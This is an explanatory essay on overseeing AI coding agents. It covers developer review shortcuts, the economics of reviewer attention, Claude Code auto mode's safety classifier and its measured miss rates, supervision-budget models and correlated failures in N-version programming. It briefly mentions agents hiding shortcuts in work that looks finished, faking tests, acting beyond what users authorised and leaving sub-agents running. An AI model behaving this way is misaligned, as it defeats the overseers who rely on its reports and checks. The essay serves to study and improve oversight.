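Developers who do not read every request may still oversee their agents in other ways. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched agents in real time. They put most of their effort in before and after the agent's work: restricting what it could touch, agreeing on a plan, breaking the task into small pieces and reviewing the finished code. Small tasks finish quickly, which reduced the need for live monitoring. This may not hold for the agents that people now leave running for hours.

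Reviewing the finished code was also difficult. Developers found an agent's code slower to read than their own. If they asked for a fix, they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts. So they took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, accepted code that passed its tests, skimmed the results or trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature in a programming language that had been unfamiliar a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". Another felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, but such agreement is reassuring only if the agents do not share blind spots.

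Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. This seems fair as long as developers review more carefully when the stakes are higher. One developer read every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. But passing tests is weak evidence that code is correct if the agent also wrote the tests, since it may have misunderstood the task in the same way both times.

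*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Passi also worked on the interview study, so the two sources are not fully independent. The laboratory's team gave agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks, then examined the results and logs. Some tasks looked complete until closer review showed that the agent had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. A reviewer who approves commands one at a time could easily miss such a failure, because each command may be permissible even when the overall method is wrong.

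Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button does not help someone who cannot tell when to press it. The laboratory's team was studying agents' failures, so it had more time and reason to look for them than a developer with a deadline.

Some experienced users may save their attention for moments when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which these users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Intervening this way works for visible problems, but would not help with a shortcut hidden in a result that looks finished.

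### When the agent is almost always right

Making agents more reliable reduces mistakes but can also make people worse at finding those that remain. Passi and Singh expect reviewers to become complacent when an agent usually succeeds. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on an economic version of the problem. As an AI system's errors become rarer, an organisation has to pay people more to keep checking carefully.

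Suppose that checking one item properly takes $1 worth of a reviewer's effort. The employer cannot see this effort, so it pays for each item that turns out right. If the AI makes one error in 20 items, a reviewer who checks nothing still gets paid for 19 of them. Checking all 20 takes $20 worth of effort and earns one extra payment, so the payment has to be at least $20 per item to make checking worthwhile. With one error in 1,000 items, the payment has to be at least $1,000 per item.

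Paying reviewers only for the errors they catch would be cheaper on average. But a reviewer who handles 90 items a day would wait about eleven days between payments, and would have a reason to reject good work. According to the Wharton article, an organisation might sensibly delay adopting the better AI, go without human checks and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

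Sending reviewers fewer requests would reduce their fatigue, but it wouldn't give them a reason to look for faults. Planted faults, which Reid and colleagues recommend for measuring reviewers, could help with both problems. If one request in 20 contained a planted fault, reviewers would regularly have something to find, and their employer could pay them for finding it. Reviewing these requests would take about 5% of their time. Another remedy, suggested in the Wharton article, is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

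### Letting a model do the approving

An obvious remedy for reviewer fatigue is to let a model answer the approval requests, since a model does not get bored. Claude Code does this in auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode later became the built-in starting mode on every plan.

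Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some actions, including reading files and editing files inside the project, need no review. A classifier, which is a language model instructed to decide whether an action is safe, checks most other actions, including shell commands. A fast filter first screens each action, erring on the side of blocking, and a slower stage then reasons about the actions it flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving an action.

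In a test on 10,000 real actions at Anthropic, the fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the slower stage cut this to 0.4%. At 0.4%, the fleet of forty agents would have about 24 harmless actions blocked a day. Most of these would not take up a reviewer's time, because the refusal goes back to the agent, which tries another approach.

The classifier's miss rate depends on the kind of danger. All these results come from Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier between some of the tests.

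| Test | Cases | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% |
| Generated attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | Not stated | 7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday work, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite their history.

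The classifier did much better than the paid testers. It blocked 800 commands that they approved, while they blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that it missed. A person who reviewed every command the classifier allowed, as inattentively as these testers did, would therefore catch only about 5% of its misses.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results from an outside test of auto mode in *Shall We Approve?*, which used 682 tasks where an ordinary request could lead to harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when an agent ran without any approval step. Auto mode also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% to 44.0%. The researchers used another company's model as the classifier, so their results are stronger evidence about the design of auto mode than about the classifier Anthropic runs.

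They found that a classifier that receives only a command's text cannot tell what the command will do, a weakness that human reviewers share. For example, a command to clean up a project's build files can delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on instructions stored in the project. Wu and colleagues built an alternative that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports the changes to the approving model and undoes the command if the model refuses it.

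Wu and colleagues compared auto mode's own classifier with their system inside Claude Code on 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool. Harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks with the classifier and 6.9% with their system. The same approving model blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of these tasks without the report and 1.0% with it. Better information therefore made the model both safer and less likely to block harmless tasks. People might benefit from such a report too, though Wu and colleagues did not test this. Their system cannot undo effects outside the isolated copy, such as a sent message, so it has to block network access during the trial run.

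The classifier is also a monitor that every session shares. In Anthropic's published description it was a Claude model, so it may have some of the agent's blind spots.

Auto mode still leaves some decisions to a person. It returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and if nobody is there to ask, the session ends. The agent can also ask the user directly when the classifier blocks something. Users who want to send code or secrets to an outside service have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes using auto mode for all his coding, usually in three or four sessions at once. He switches back to manual review when the agent's work affects other teams.

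People also have to review the finished code. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more sets of code changes. Some of this may be because more productive developers adopted it sooner. But if auto mode caused the whole increase, a team that reviewed 40 sets of changes a week would have 50 to review after adopting it, with the same reviewers.

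## Two models for dividing a supervision budget among agents

A team with 50 sets of code changes to review and time for 40 must decide which to skip or skim. Two papers model such decisions mathematically. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, looks for the least oversight that keeps a system's output above a chosen quality. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks how many agents an organisation should run, how it should reward them and how much supervision it should buy. Both papers weigh the benefit of a little more oversight against its cost. A smaller example, which comes from neither paper, shows how this works.

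### Where the next hour does most good

Suppose the software company with forty agents lets ten of its coding agents release code to customers. It now has three groups: refund agents, release agents, and test agents confined to a test environment. Without review, their expected harms are 100, 20 and 1 a day, where expected harm is the harm each possible mishap would do, multiplied by its probability and summed over all mishaps. One reviewer has six hours a day to divide among the groups. Each hour spent on a group multiplies its remaining expected harm by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, so each hour removes about 39% of what is left.

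| Group | Harm without review | Harm left after two hours each | Hours in the best split | Harm left in the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agents | 100 | 36.8 | 4.6 | 10 |
| Release agents | 20 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Test agents | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 121 | 44.5 | 6 | 21 |

Starting from equal shares, the reviewer could move six minutes from the test agents to the refund agents. This would reduce harm from the refund agents by about 1.8 units and increase harm from the test agents by only 0.02. The reviewer can keep reducing total harm by moving time to groups where an extra minute prevents more harm, until an extra minute prevents the same amount in every group that gets any time.

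In this example an extra hour starts removing harm at a rate of half of whatever is left. The rates are therefore equal when the refund and release agents have the same harm left:

**100 × e^(−0.5a) = 20 × e^(−0.5b), with a + b = 6**

The solution is a = 4.6 hours for the refund agents and b = 1.4 hours for the release agents, which leaves 10 units of harm in each group. The test agents start with only 1 unit, so the first minute spent reviewing them prevents less harm than another minute spent on either of the other groups. They would get time only if the reviewer had more than about 15 hours.

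The company doesn't need to match this split exactly. Dividing the hours in proportion to harm leaves 21.5, and spending all six on the refund agents leaves 26. Most of the gain over equal shares comes from getting the order of priorities roughly right.

Software can do some of this sorting. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a first check that takes little compute decides whether a language model should run a full audit. In two simulated systems, this method caught all 20 attacks, as full auditing did, and used 82% and 86% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes). But with only 20 attacks, catching all of them is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 14%.

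When agents are waiting for a person's answers, the most important question may not be the best one to answer first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that can also search for the information themselves, even after asking, so an agent might soon settle an important question without help. If only the person can supply the answers and each takes equally long, the person should normally take the most important question first, a scheduling rule that dates from 1956.

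### Wrong estimates and random checks

The best split depends on estimates of harm, which may be wrong. Suppose someone gives the test agents a password for the live customer database, and their expected harm rises to 50 without the company noticing. Or suppose the company has mixed up its estimates for the two largest risks, and the release agents actually have the expected harm of 100.

| What is true | Harm left by the planned split | Harm left by equal shares |
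|---|---|---|
| The estimates are right | 21 | 44.5 |
| The test agents' harm is 50 | 70 | 62.5 |
| The refund agents' harm is 20 and the release agents' is 100 | 53 | 44.5 |

The planned split still works well when the company badly misjudges a small risk. It beats equal shares until the test agents' true harm passes about 38, compared with an estimate of 1. Mixing up the two largest risks does more damage because most of the hours then go to the wrong agents. The company could also be wrong about what an hour of review achieves. If reviewers cannot recognise a harmful refund, extra hours on the refund agents achieve little, and a spending cap may help more.

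If a group is never reviewed, an error in its estimated harm can last indefinitely. Reviewing the refund agents shows how harmful they are, but nobody reviews the test agents, so the estimate of their harm stays at 1 whatever they do. Reviewers must therefore also check some actions at random, including in groups to which the calculation assigns no reviews.

If the reviewer spends half an hour a day on the test agents, the harm left rises from 21 to about 23.4, assuming the original estimates are right. At four minutes each, this pays for seven checks. If a fraction *f* of the test agents' actions is bad, the chance that at least one appears among *n* random checks is:

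**1 − (1 − f)^n**

If 10% of actions are bad, 29 checks, or about four days of checking, give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 2% are bad, the same chance requires 149 checks, or about three weeks. A tired reviewer who recognises only half of the bad actions would need about twice as long. The formula also assumes that bad actions occur independently, so it doesn't hold if they all happen in one afternoon, when checks on other days would find nothing.

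The US tax authority faces a similar problem and runs two kinds of audit, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). Operational audits aim to collect money from taxpayers who have not complied. A separate research programme audits a stratified random sample, dividing taxpayers into classes and picking at random within each. The authority uses the results to estimate how much non-compliance there is and to help train the model that predicts which returns are risky. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers and neglect areas of known non-compliance. For the software company, the equivalent burden is the extra 2.4 units of harm, which it accepts so that it can find out if the other estimates are wrong.

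Checks can also change how people work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions verified automated output more carefully. It proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they cannot explain a piece, work on it stops until they can. Auditing only a sample limits the work involved, and staff have a reason to understand every piece because they do not know which ones the auditors will pick.

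### How much to delegate and how much to review

Azevedo, an independent researcher in São Paulo, starts from a minimum quality target instead of a fixed number of hours. His "Minimum Sufficient Oversight Principle" is to use as little oversight as possible while meeting that target. He distinguishes the share of each kind of task that an organisation delegates to its agents, which he calls α (alpha), from the share of the results that someone reviews. For example, a company could delegate all its refunds and review 5% of them, or delegate half and review all of that half.

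The principle sets α. It counts the burden of delegating a kind of task as α² multiplied by a weight, so doubling the share delegated quadruples the burden. The weight comes from Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much each observed outcome reveals about a success rate. If *s* is the share of an agent's outputs that are right before anyone corrects them, the cheapest way of meeting the target is:

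**α proportional to s × √(s(1 − s)), up to a ceiling for each kind of task**

Azevedo calls this "water-filling", after Claude Shannon's method of dividing a transmitter's power among radio channels. Power fills the channels like water poured into an uneven basin, where the deepest parts fill first and the highest may stay dry. Likewise, the test agents get none of the reviewer's six hours until the other groups' harm has fallen to their level. Azevedo's formula, by contrast, gives every kind of task some of the budget unless the agent always fails or always succeeds at it.

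The formula delegates the most work to an agent that is right 75% of the time. An agent that is right half the time gets 77% as much, and one that is right 99% of the time gets only 30% as much. This is odd, because most managers would delegate more to the better agent. Azevedo explains that review rarely finds errors in very strong work, but that is a reason to review the agent less, not to give it less to do. The formula is therefore a poor guide to dividing reviewers' hours. A separate rule in the paper orders reviews by the Fisher weight itself. Azevedo describes this rule as concentrating on uncertain cases, but on its face the weight is smallest for an agent that is right half the time.

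His formula for the share of outputs that needs review is more useful. If reviewers catch a fraction *c* of the errors they look at, then:

**share to review ≥ (target − s) / ((1 − s) × c)**

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of errors and the quality target is 80%. The organisation must then review at least 85% of the outputs. If the agent were right 75% of the time, it would need to review only 31%. The 55% agent would miss a 90% target even if reviewers checked every output, because quality would reach only 84%. In such cases, Azevedo advises against delegating the task until the organisation has a better agent, better reviewers or smaller tasks.

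The software company's three reviewers can examine 4.5% of its agents' actions. If they catch 65% of the errors in the actions they review, reviewing a random 4.5% would remove only about 3% of all errors. Human reviewers can noticeably reduce errors in a fleet of this size only if something directs them to the actions that most need review.

### Good results that hide a weak agent

Reviewers who correct an agent's mistakes also improve its record. Azevedo calls this "masking". In one of his examples, an agent's own outputs are right two-thirds of the time and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, so 90% of the finished work is right. A manager who sees only the 90% might conclude that the agent no longer needs much review, but without review only 67% of the work would be right.

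So he recommends recording results both before and after correction and basing an agent's freedom on the earlier figure. This would show, for each section of a pipeline, which agents are weak and which have diligent reviewers. The earlier figure is harder to get because someone has to judge the agent's uncorrected work. Random checks can supply it if reviewers grade the outputs they sample before correcting them.

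### The capacity theorem

Azevedo also proves a limit on what a partly reviewed system can achieve, using Shannon's theory of communication. He treats each task as a bit (a 0 or a 1) sent through a noisy channel. The channel flips the bit with probability ε₀ if nobody reviews the task and with a lower probability ε₁ if somebody does. When a fraction *B* of the tasks gets a review, and a log shows which ones, the capacity in bits per task is:

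**C = (1 − B)(1 − H(ε₀)) + B(1 − H(ε₁))**

Here *H* is the entropy, which measures uncertainty and runs from 0 when the outcome is certain to 1 for a fair coin toss. If an agent is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of its errors, ε₁ is 7%. Capacity is then 0.28 bits with no review, 0.46 with half the tasks reviewed and 0.63 with all reviewed. According to the theorem, a suitable code can make errors as rare as the designer likes if the information per task stays below capacity, and no code can do so above it.

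Such a code spreads information over many tasks, so that the correct ones make up for the wrong ones. A company can't do this with refunds, since 99 correct refunds don't repair a mistaken one. The proof also covers only policies that review every task with the same probability, regardless of the task or what happened before. These policies can't direct reviewers to the riskiest agents, so the theorem doesn't show how to divide reviewers' attention. The model assumes a fixed catch rate, so more review always helps, whereas tired reviewers can catch less when they review more.

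Azevedo tested the theory mainly in simulations. Sending work to a suitable corrector and reviewing it in order of priority raised quality from 0.545 to 0.579. For pipelines of different lengths, the formulas matched the simulated quality to within 0.002. But the simulator uses the same assumptions as the formulas, so the match mostly confirms that the algebra is correct.

Azevedo also applied the method to a reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items, in which one agent writes code, another reviews it, and three checks precede the final decision. The reviewing agent was right 62% of the time before correction and 90% after. He concluded that the company should improve this agent or simplify the later steps before putting more effort into the final check, because the agent's errors affect every later step. He calls the workflow "semi-real" and acknowledges that he has not studied the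 method in production or compared it with strong alternatives.

### Ray's principal, workers and supervisor

Ray, of Texas A&M University's business school, treats the problem as one of pay. In his model, a principal designs a system of *n* worker agents. Each worker chooses how much effort to make, and effort uses up its resources. The principal cannot observe this effort directly, only a noisy measure of the whole team's output. It pays each worker a fixed amount plus a reward, *b*, for every unit of measured output.

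The workers dislike unpredictable pay. Noise in the measure makes their pay unpredictable, so the principal has to compensate them for it or weaken the reward. For a team of a given size, the best reward is:

**b = q / (1 + r c σ² G(n))**

Here *q* is the price of a unit of output, *r* is the workers' dislike of risk, *c* is their cost of effort and σ² is the basic level of noise. *G(n)* describes how noise grows as the team gets larger, and Ray assumes the noise grows faster than the team.

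Suppose *G(n)* is n² and r × c × σ² is 0.01. The most profitable team then has ten workers, each with a reward of half the price. If the noise quadruples and the principal has to keep all ten, the best reward falls to a fifth of the price and the workers put in less effort. If the principal can change the team size, it does better by cutting the team to five. The total noise is then the same as before, so the reward can stay at half the price.

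In the model, team size therefore changes with conditions, while workers' rewards do not. This holds exactly only if the workers are identical and *G(n)* is a power of *n*, such as n² or n³. For other functions that Ray considers, rewards change somewhat, but less than they would in a team of fixed size.

Ray then adds a supervisor, which may itself be an AI agent and can reduce the noise by using resources to monitor the workers. The supervisor's pay also depends on the team's measured output, and it too dislikes unpredictable pay, so it monitors the workers partly to steady its own income. A larger team becomes worthwhile when the supervisor needs fewer resources to monitor it. A simple mechanical monitor is enough when noise is very low, and motivating a supervisor costs too much when noise is very high. The supervisor's reward changes with conditions, unlike the workers' rewards.

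Ray interprets the dislike of risk, *r*, as a preference for safety, and finds that a stronger preference leads to less total monitoring but also to smaller teams, which leaves fewer agents to monitor. If noise grows with the square of team size, his formulas imply that doubling *r* halves both team size and total monitoring, so monitoring per agent stays the same.

### Should the best supervisor watch the best agents?

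Ray also concludes that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers, because efficient workers respond more strongly to a reward, which makes an accurate measure of their output worth more. He gives no separate proof, but the result follows from his profit formula when noise grows with the square of team size. Suppose there are two possible teams, one with workers whose effort costs twice as much as the other's, and two supervisors, one of whom costs twice as much to use as the other. Pairing the better supervisor with the better workers then yields 70% more total profit than the opposite pairing.

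But the principal in Ray's model maximises profit, and the formula has no term for harm. Suppose a strong agent makes a harmful error in 1% of its actions and a weak one in 10%. One supervisor catches 90% of errors and another catches 50%. If each agent takes 100 actions, about 5.1 harmful errors get through when the better supervisor watches the strong agent, compared with 1.5 when the better supervisor watches the weak one.

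The strong agent may have the more dangerous job. If each of its errors did more than ten times as much harm as each of the weak agent's, it should get the better supervisor. An organisation concerned with safety should assign its better supervisors to the agents with the higher expected harm, which depends on how often they make errors and how much harm each error does. An agent's ability is a poor guide to expected harm, especially when a company gives its best agents the widest permissions.

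Matching the best with the best is not always optimal in economic models of human teams either. *Monitoring Teams* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2024) models a principal who divides workers into groups and receives one signal of joint performance from each group. In the optimal division, the groups are equal in size and mix workers who find effort hard with workers who find it easy. Under some conditions, the workers who find effort hardest also get the closest monitoring.

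### Do language models work for rewards?

Ray's model builds on *Performance monitoring by managerial teams* (Liang, Rajan and Ray, 2016), which modelled human managers who may leave the monitoring to one another. People choose how hard to work and care about their pay, but most language models in use today get no payment for a task, and their weights do not change while they do it. To get more effort from an agent, an operator gives it more computing time, a better model or clearer instructions.

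Rewards do shape a model during training, and Ray says that his agents are more like reinforcement learning agents than like a language model alone. But his workers can raise the expected measure of their output only by doing more work. Models that learn from rewards sometimes raise it in other ways, and Bodkin and colleagues mention incomplete implementations and faked tests among the known examples. Ray's model excludes the possibility that a stronger reward could encourage more of this behavior.

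His account of AI supervisors has a similar weakness. A human reviewer might need a bonus to read every log, particularly when errors are rare, but a monitoring model does not. The idea that output becomes harder to judge as a team grows, and that running fewer agents is one way to deal with this, does not depend on rewards.

### How large a team can get

The software company can work out such a limit from its reviewers' time. If it wants people to examine at least 5% of every agent's actions, each agent needs 7.5 reviews a day. The three reviewers can do 270 a day, enough for 36 agents, which is four fewer than the company has. It could hire another reviewer, accept lower coverage or switch some agents off. Pooling the reviewers would shorten waits but would not increase the number of reviews they can do.

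Adding agents may not get more work done. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, with the same total computing budget. The teams' results ranged from 81% better than a single agent's, on a financial task that agents could divide, to 70% worse, on a planning task whose steps depended on one another. Extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time.

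Teams whose members worked separately, with nobody checking the results before combining them, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator. The researchers' statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide. The budget was also fixed, so each agent in a larger team had less computing power. A company that buys more for every new agent would avoid this problem. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reviews other work in which gains levelled off or reversed as teams grew, and attributes this to redundant outputs, a lack of diversity and coordination overhead.

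Agents can also start other agents, so a company may exceed its limit without anyone deciding to. Reid and colleagues recommend that the platform enforce a cap on the number of sub-agents running at once. The cap also limits the damage from any sub-agents that keep running after the agent that started them has stopped.

### Errors that occur together

In the example with three groups, correlation between the groups' errors does not change the best split, because the expected total harm is the sum of the groups' expected harms. If a faulty model update makes all the groups fail on the same day, the average harm can still be 21 a day, but the company has more quiet days and a few very bad ones, when six hours of review are far too few. A company that could not survive such a day should not base its plan on average harm.

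Azevedo's theorem assumes that components fail independently once their inputs are given. He also simulates one common cause of failure, in which two agents depend on the same source and a third combines their work. The shared source lowers average quality by less than 1%, but when it fails, the quality of the combined work drops by 29%. He therefore recommends fixing the source instead of adding checks at the end. His model does not cover a hidden weakness that an agent shares with its reviewer. It keeps the reviewer's catch rate at 65% or 70%, even for errors that both would make.

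Ray uses a single noise term for the whole team and does not model individual errors. Still, correlation could explain why noise grows faster than the team, which he assumes. Suppose each worker's output carries its own error and any two errors have correlation ρ. The total noise is then proportional to n + ρn(n − 1), and putting this into Ray's condition for the best team gives:

**n = 1 / √(ρ r c σ²)**

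With r × c × σ² at 0.01 as before, the best team has 10 workers if their errors always coincide, 18 if ρ is 0.3 and 32 if ρ is 0.1. If the errors are independent, the formula sets no limit on team size. This extension is not in Ray's paper, but it keeps his doubtful assumption that agents work for rewards. It also keeps his assumption that more monitoring always reduces the noise, even if the supervisor runs on the same model as the workers and misreads the same outputs.

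## The 1986 experiment in which independently written programs failed together

N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, is meant to avoid shared mistakes in software. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer.

If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and they fail independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million. Some advocates concluded that programs used together could each be less reliable than a program used alone would need to be, and one suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg.

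### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested whether independently written programs fail independently, and reported the results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program received up to 100 points from a radar, checked 15 conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Including the intermediate results, it gave 241 yes-or-no answers for each input.

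The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other. They received 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 answers differed from the reference. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about 20 years of real use.

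The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%, and the average program failed on 702.

### Failures on the same inputs

But the failures often coincided. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
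|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Even independent programs sometimes fail on the same input by chance, so Knight and Leveson calculated how often this should happen. They multiplied the 27 success rates to get the probability that no program fails on an input, then worked out the probability that exactly one fails. Subtracting both from 1 leaves *P*, the probability that two or more fail. Over *n* inputs, the expected number of joint failures is *nP*, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts at 127 for this experiment. The test compares this with *K*, the number observed:

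**z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)) = 100.5**

The observed number was therefore about 100 standard deviations too high. If the programs had failed independently, the chance of it being more than 2.33 standard deviations too high would have been less than 1%, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

Programs written at different universities also failed together, so the students' shared teachers do not explain the result. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on the same 323. Given the two programs' failure rates, chance alone would have produced less than one shared failure on average.

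### The mistakes behind the failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The faults that only one programmer made were often slips, such as typing the wrong index for a list of coordinates. The shared faults tended to be subtler. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, so borderline cases came out differently.

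Another shared mistake was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle measured at one of the points is 180 degrees when that point is between the other two and zero when it is at an end. Some programmers checked for only one of these cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did.

Knight and Leveson blamed these mistakes on gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier study. When they asked the students which parts of the task were hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

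Two programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated and were in quite different parts of the programs. The cosine mistake, by contrast, occurred in four programs, but there were only eight inputs on which it made more than one of them fail. Comparing the faults in two programs is therefore a poor way to predict how often they will fail together.

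### How difficulty alone causes correlation

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate work does not guarantee independent failures. For each input *x*, let θ(x) (theta) be the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

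**P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)**

Here E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The first term is the risk if the programs failed independently, and the second is the extra risk. The extra risk is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is unlikely in any real task.

Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.41. The average program fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 5% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.05² = 0.25% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69%, nearly seven times as many.

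When the first program fails, there is an 82% chance that the input is hard, so the second program is much more likely to fail too. The error correlation is 0.3, the same as for the two monitors that read the same incomplete log. These two programs, however, share only the task.

Shared difficulty also weakens majority voting. With the same easy and hard inputs, the system fails this often:

| Programs voting | If failures were independent | With easy and hard inputs |
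|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3.3% |

Extra programs nearly eliminate failures on the easy inputs but help little on the hard ones. If θ on the hard inputs were 0.6 instead of 0.41, voting would increase failures there. The majority vote of three programs would be wrong on 65% of those inputs, compared with 60% for a single program, and adding more programs would raise the failure rate towards 100%.

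Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a very reliable system might need. They assumed that each program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and set a target of less than one failure in a billion for the system. Five programs would meet that target if they failed independently, but 17 would be needed with the spread of difficulty they assumed. Nobody had measured the real spread, so the figure of 17 is only an illustration.

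### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, everyone draws from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input may then be hard for one method and easy for the other. With separate difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the formula becomes:

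**P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)**

The covariance is positive if the methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Since a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two different methods could in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose methods A and B each have the same mix of easy and hard inputs as before, but none of A's hard inputs are hard for B. Each program still fails on 5% of inputs. Both programs fail with probability 0.41 × 0.01 on the 20% of inputs that are hard for one method, and with probability 0.01 × 0.01 on the other 80%. In total, they fail together on 0.09% of inputs, compared with 0.25% under independence. If all the hard inputs were hard for both methods, the programs would fail together on 1.69% of inputs, as before.

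Finding two methods like this is difficult. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from Knight and Leveson's data and found it was positive. It was negative in another experiment, which the review describes as rather contrived. Also, if B's programs failed much more often than A's, two programs written with A could be safer than one of each, even though their failures would coincide more.

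Forcing teams to work separately can also do harm. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because separating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing relied on that communication to catch errors in the requirements, which all the teams would have shared.

### The dispute over the experiment

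Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for years. They argued that it had not followed proper N-version methods and that its results reflected what Avizienis called a "casual programming process". Knight and Leveson answered these criticisms point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the results.

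The critics thought that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs and that the acceptance tests only decided which programs entered the experiment. The finished programs failed less often than programs with published failure rates from the critics' own experiments. Better testing might not have helped much, because a tester can overlook the same cases as a programmer. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which testing makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

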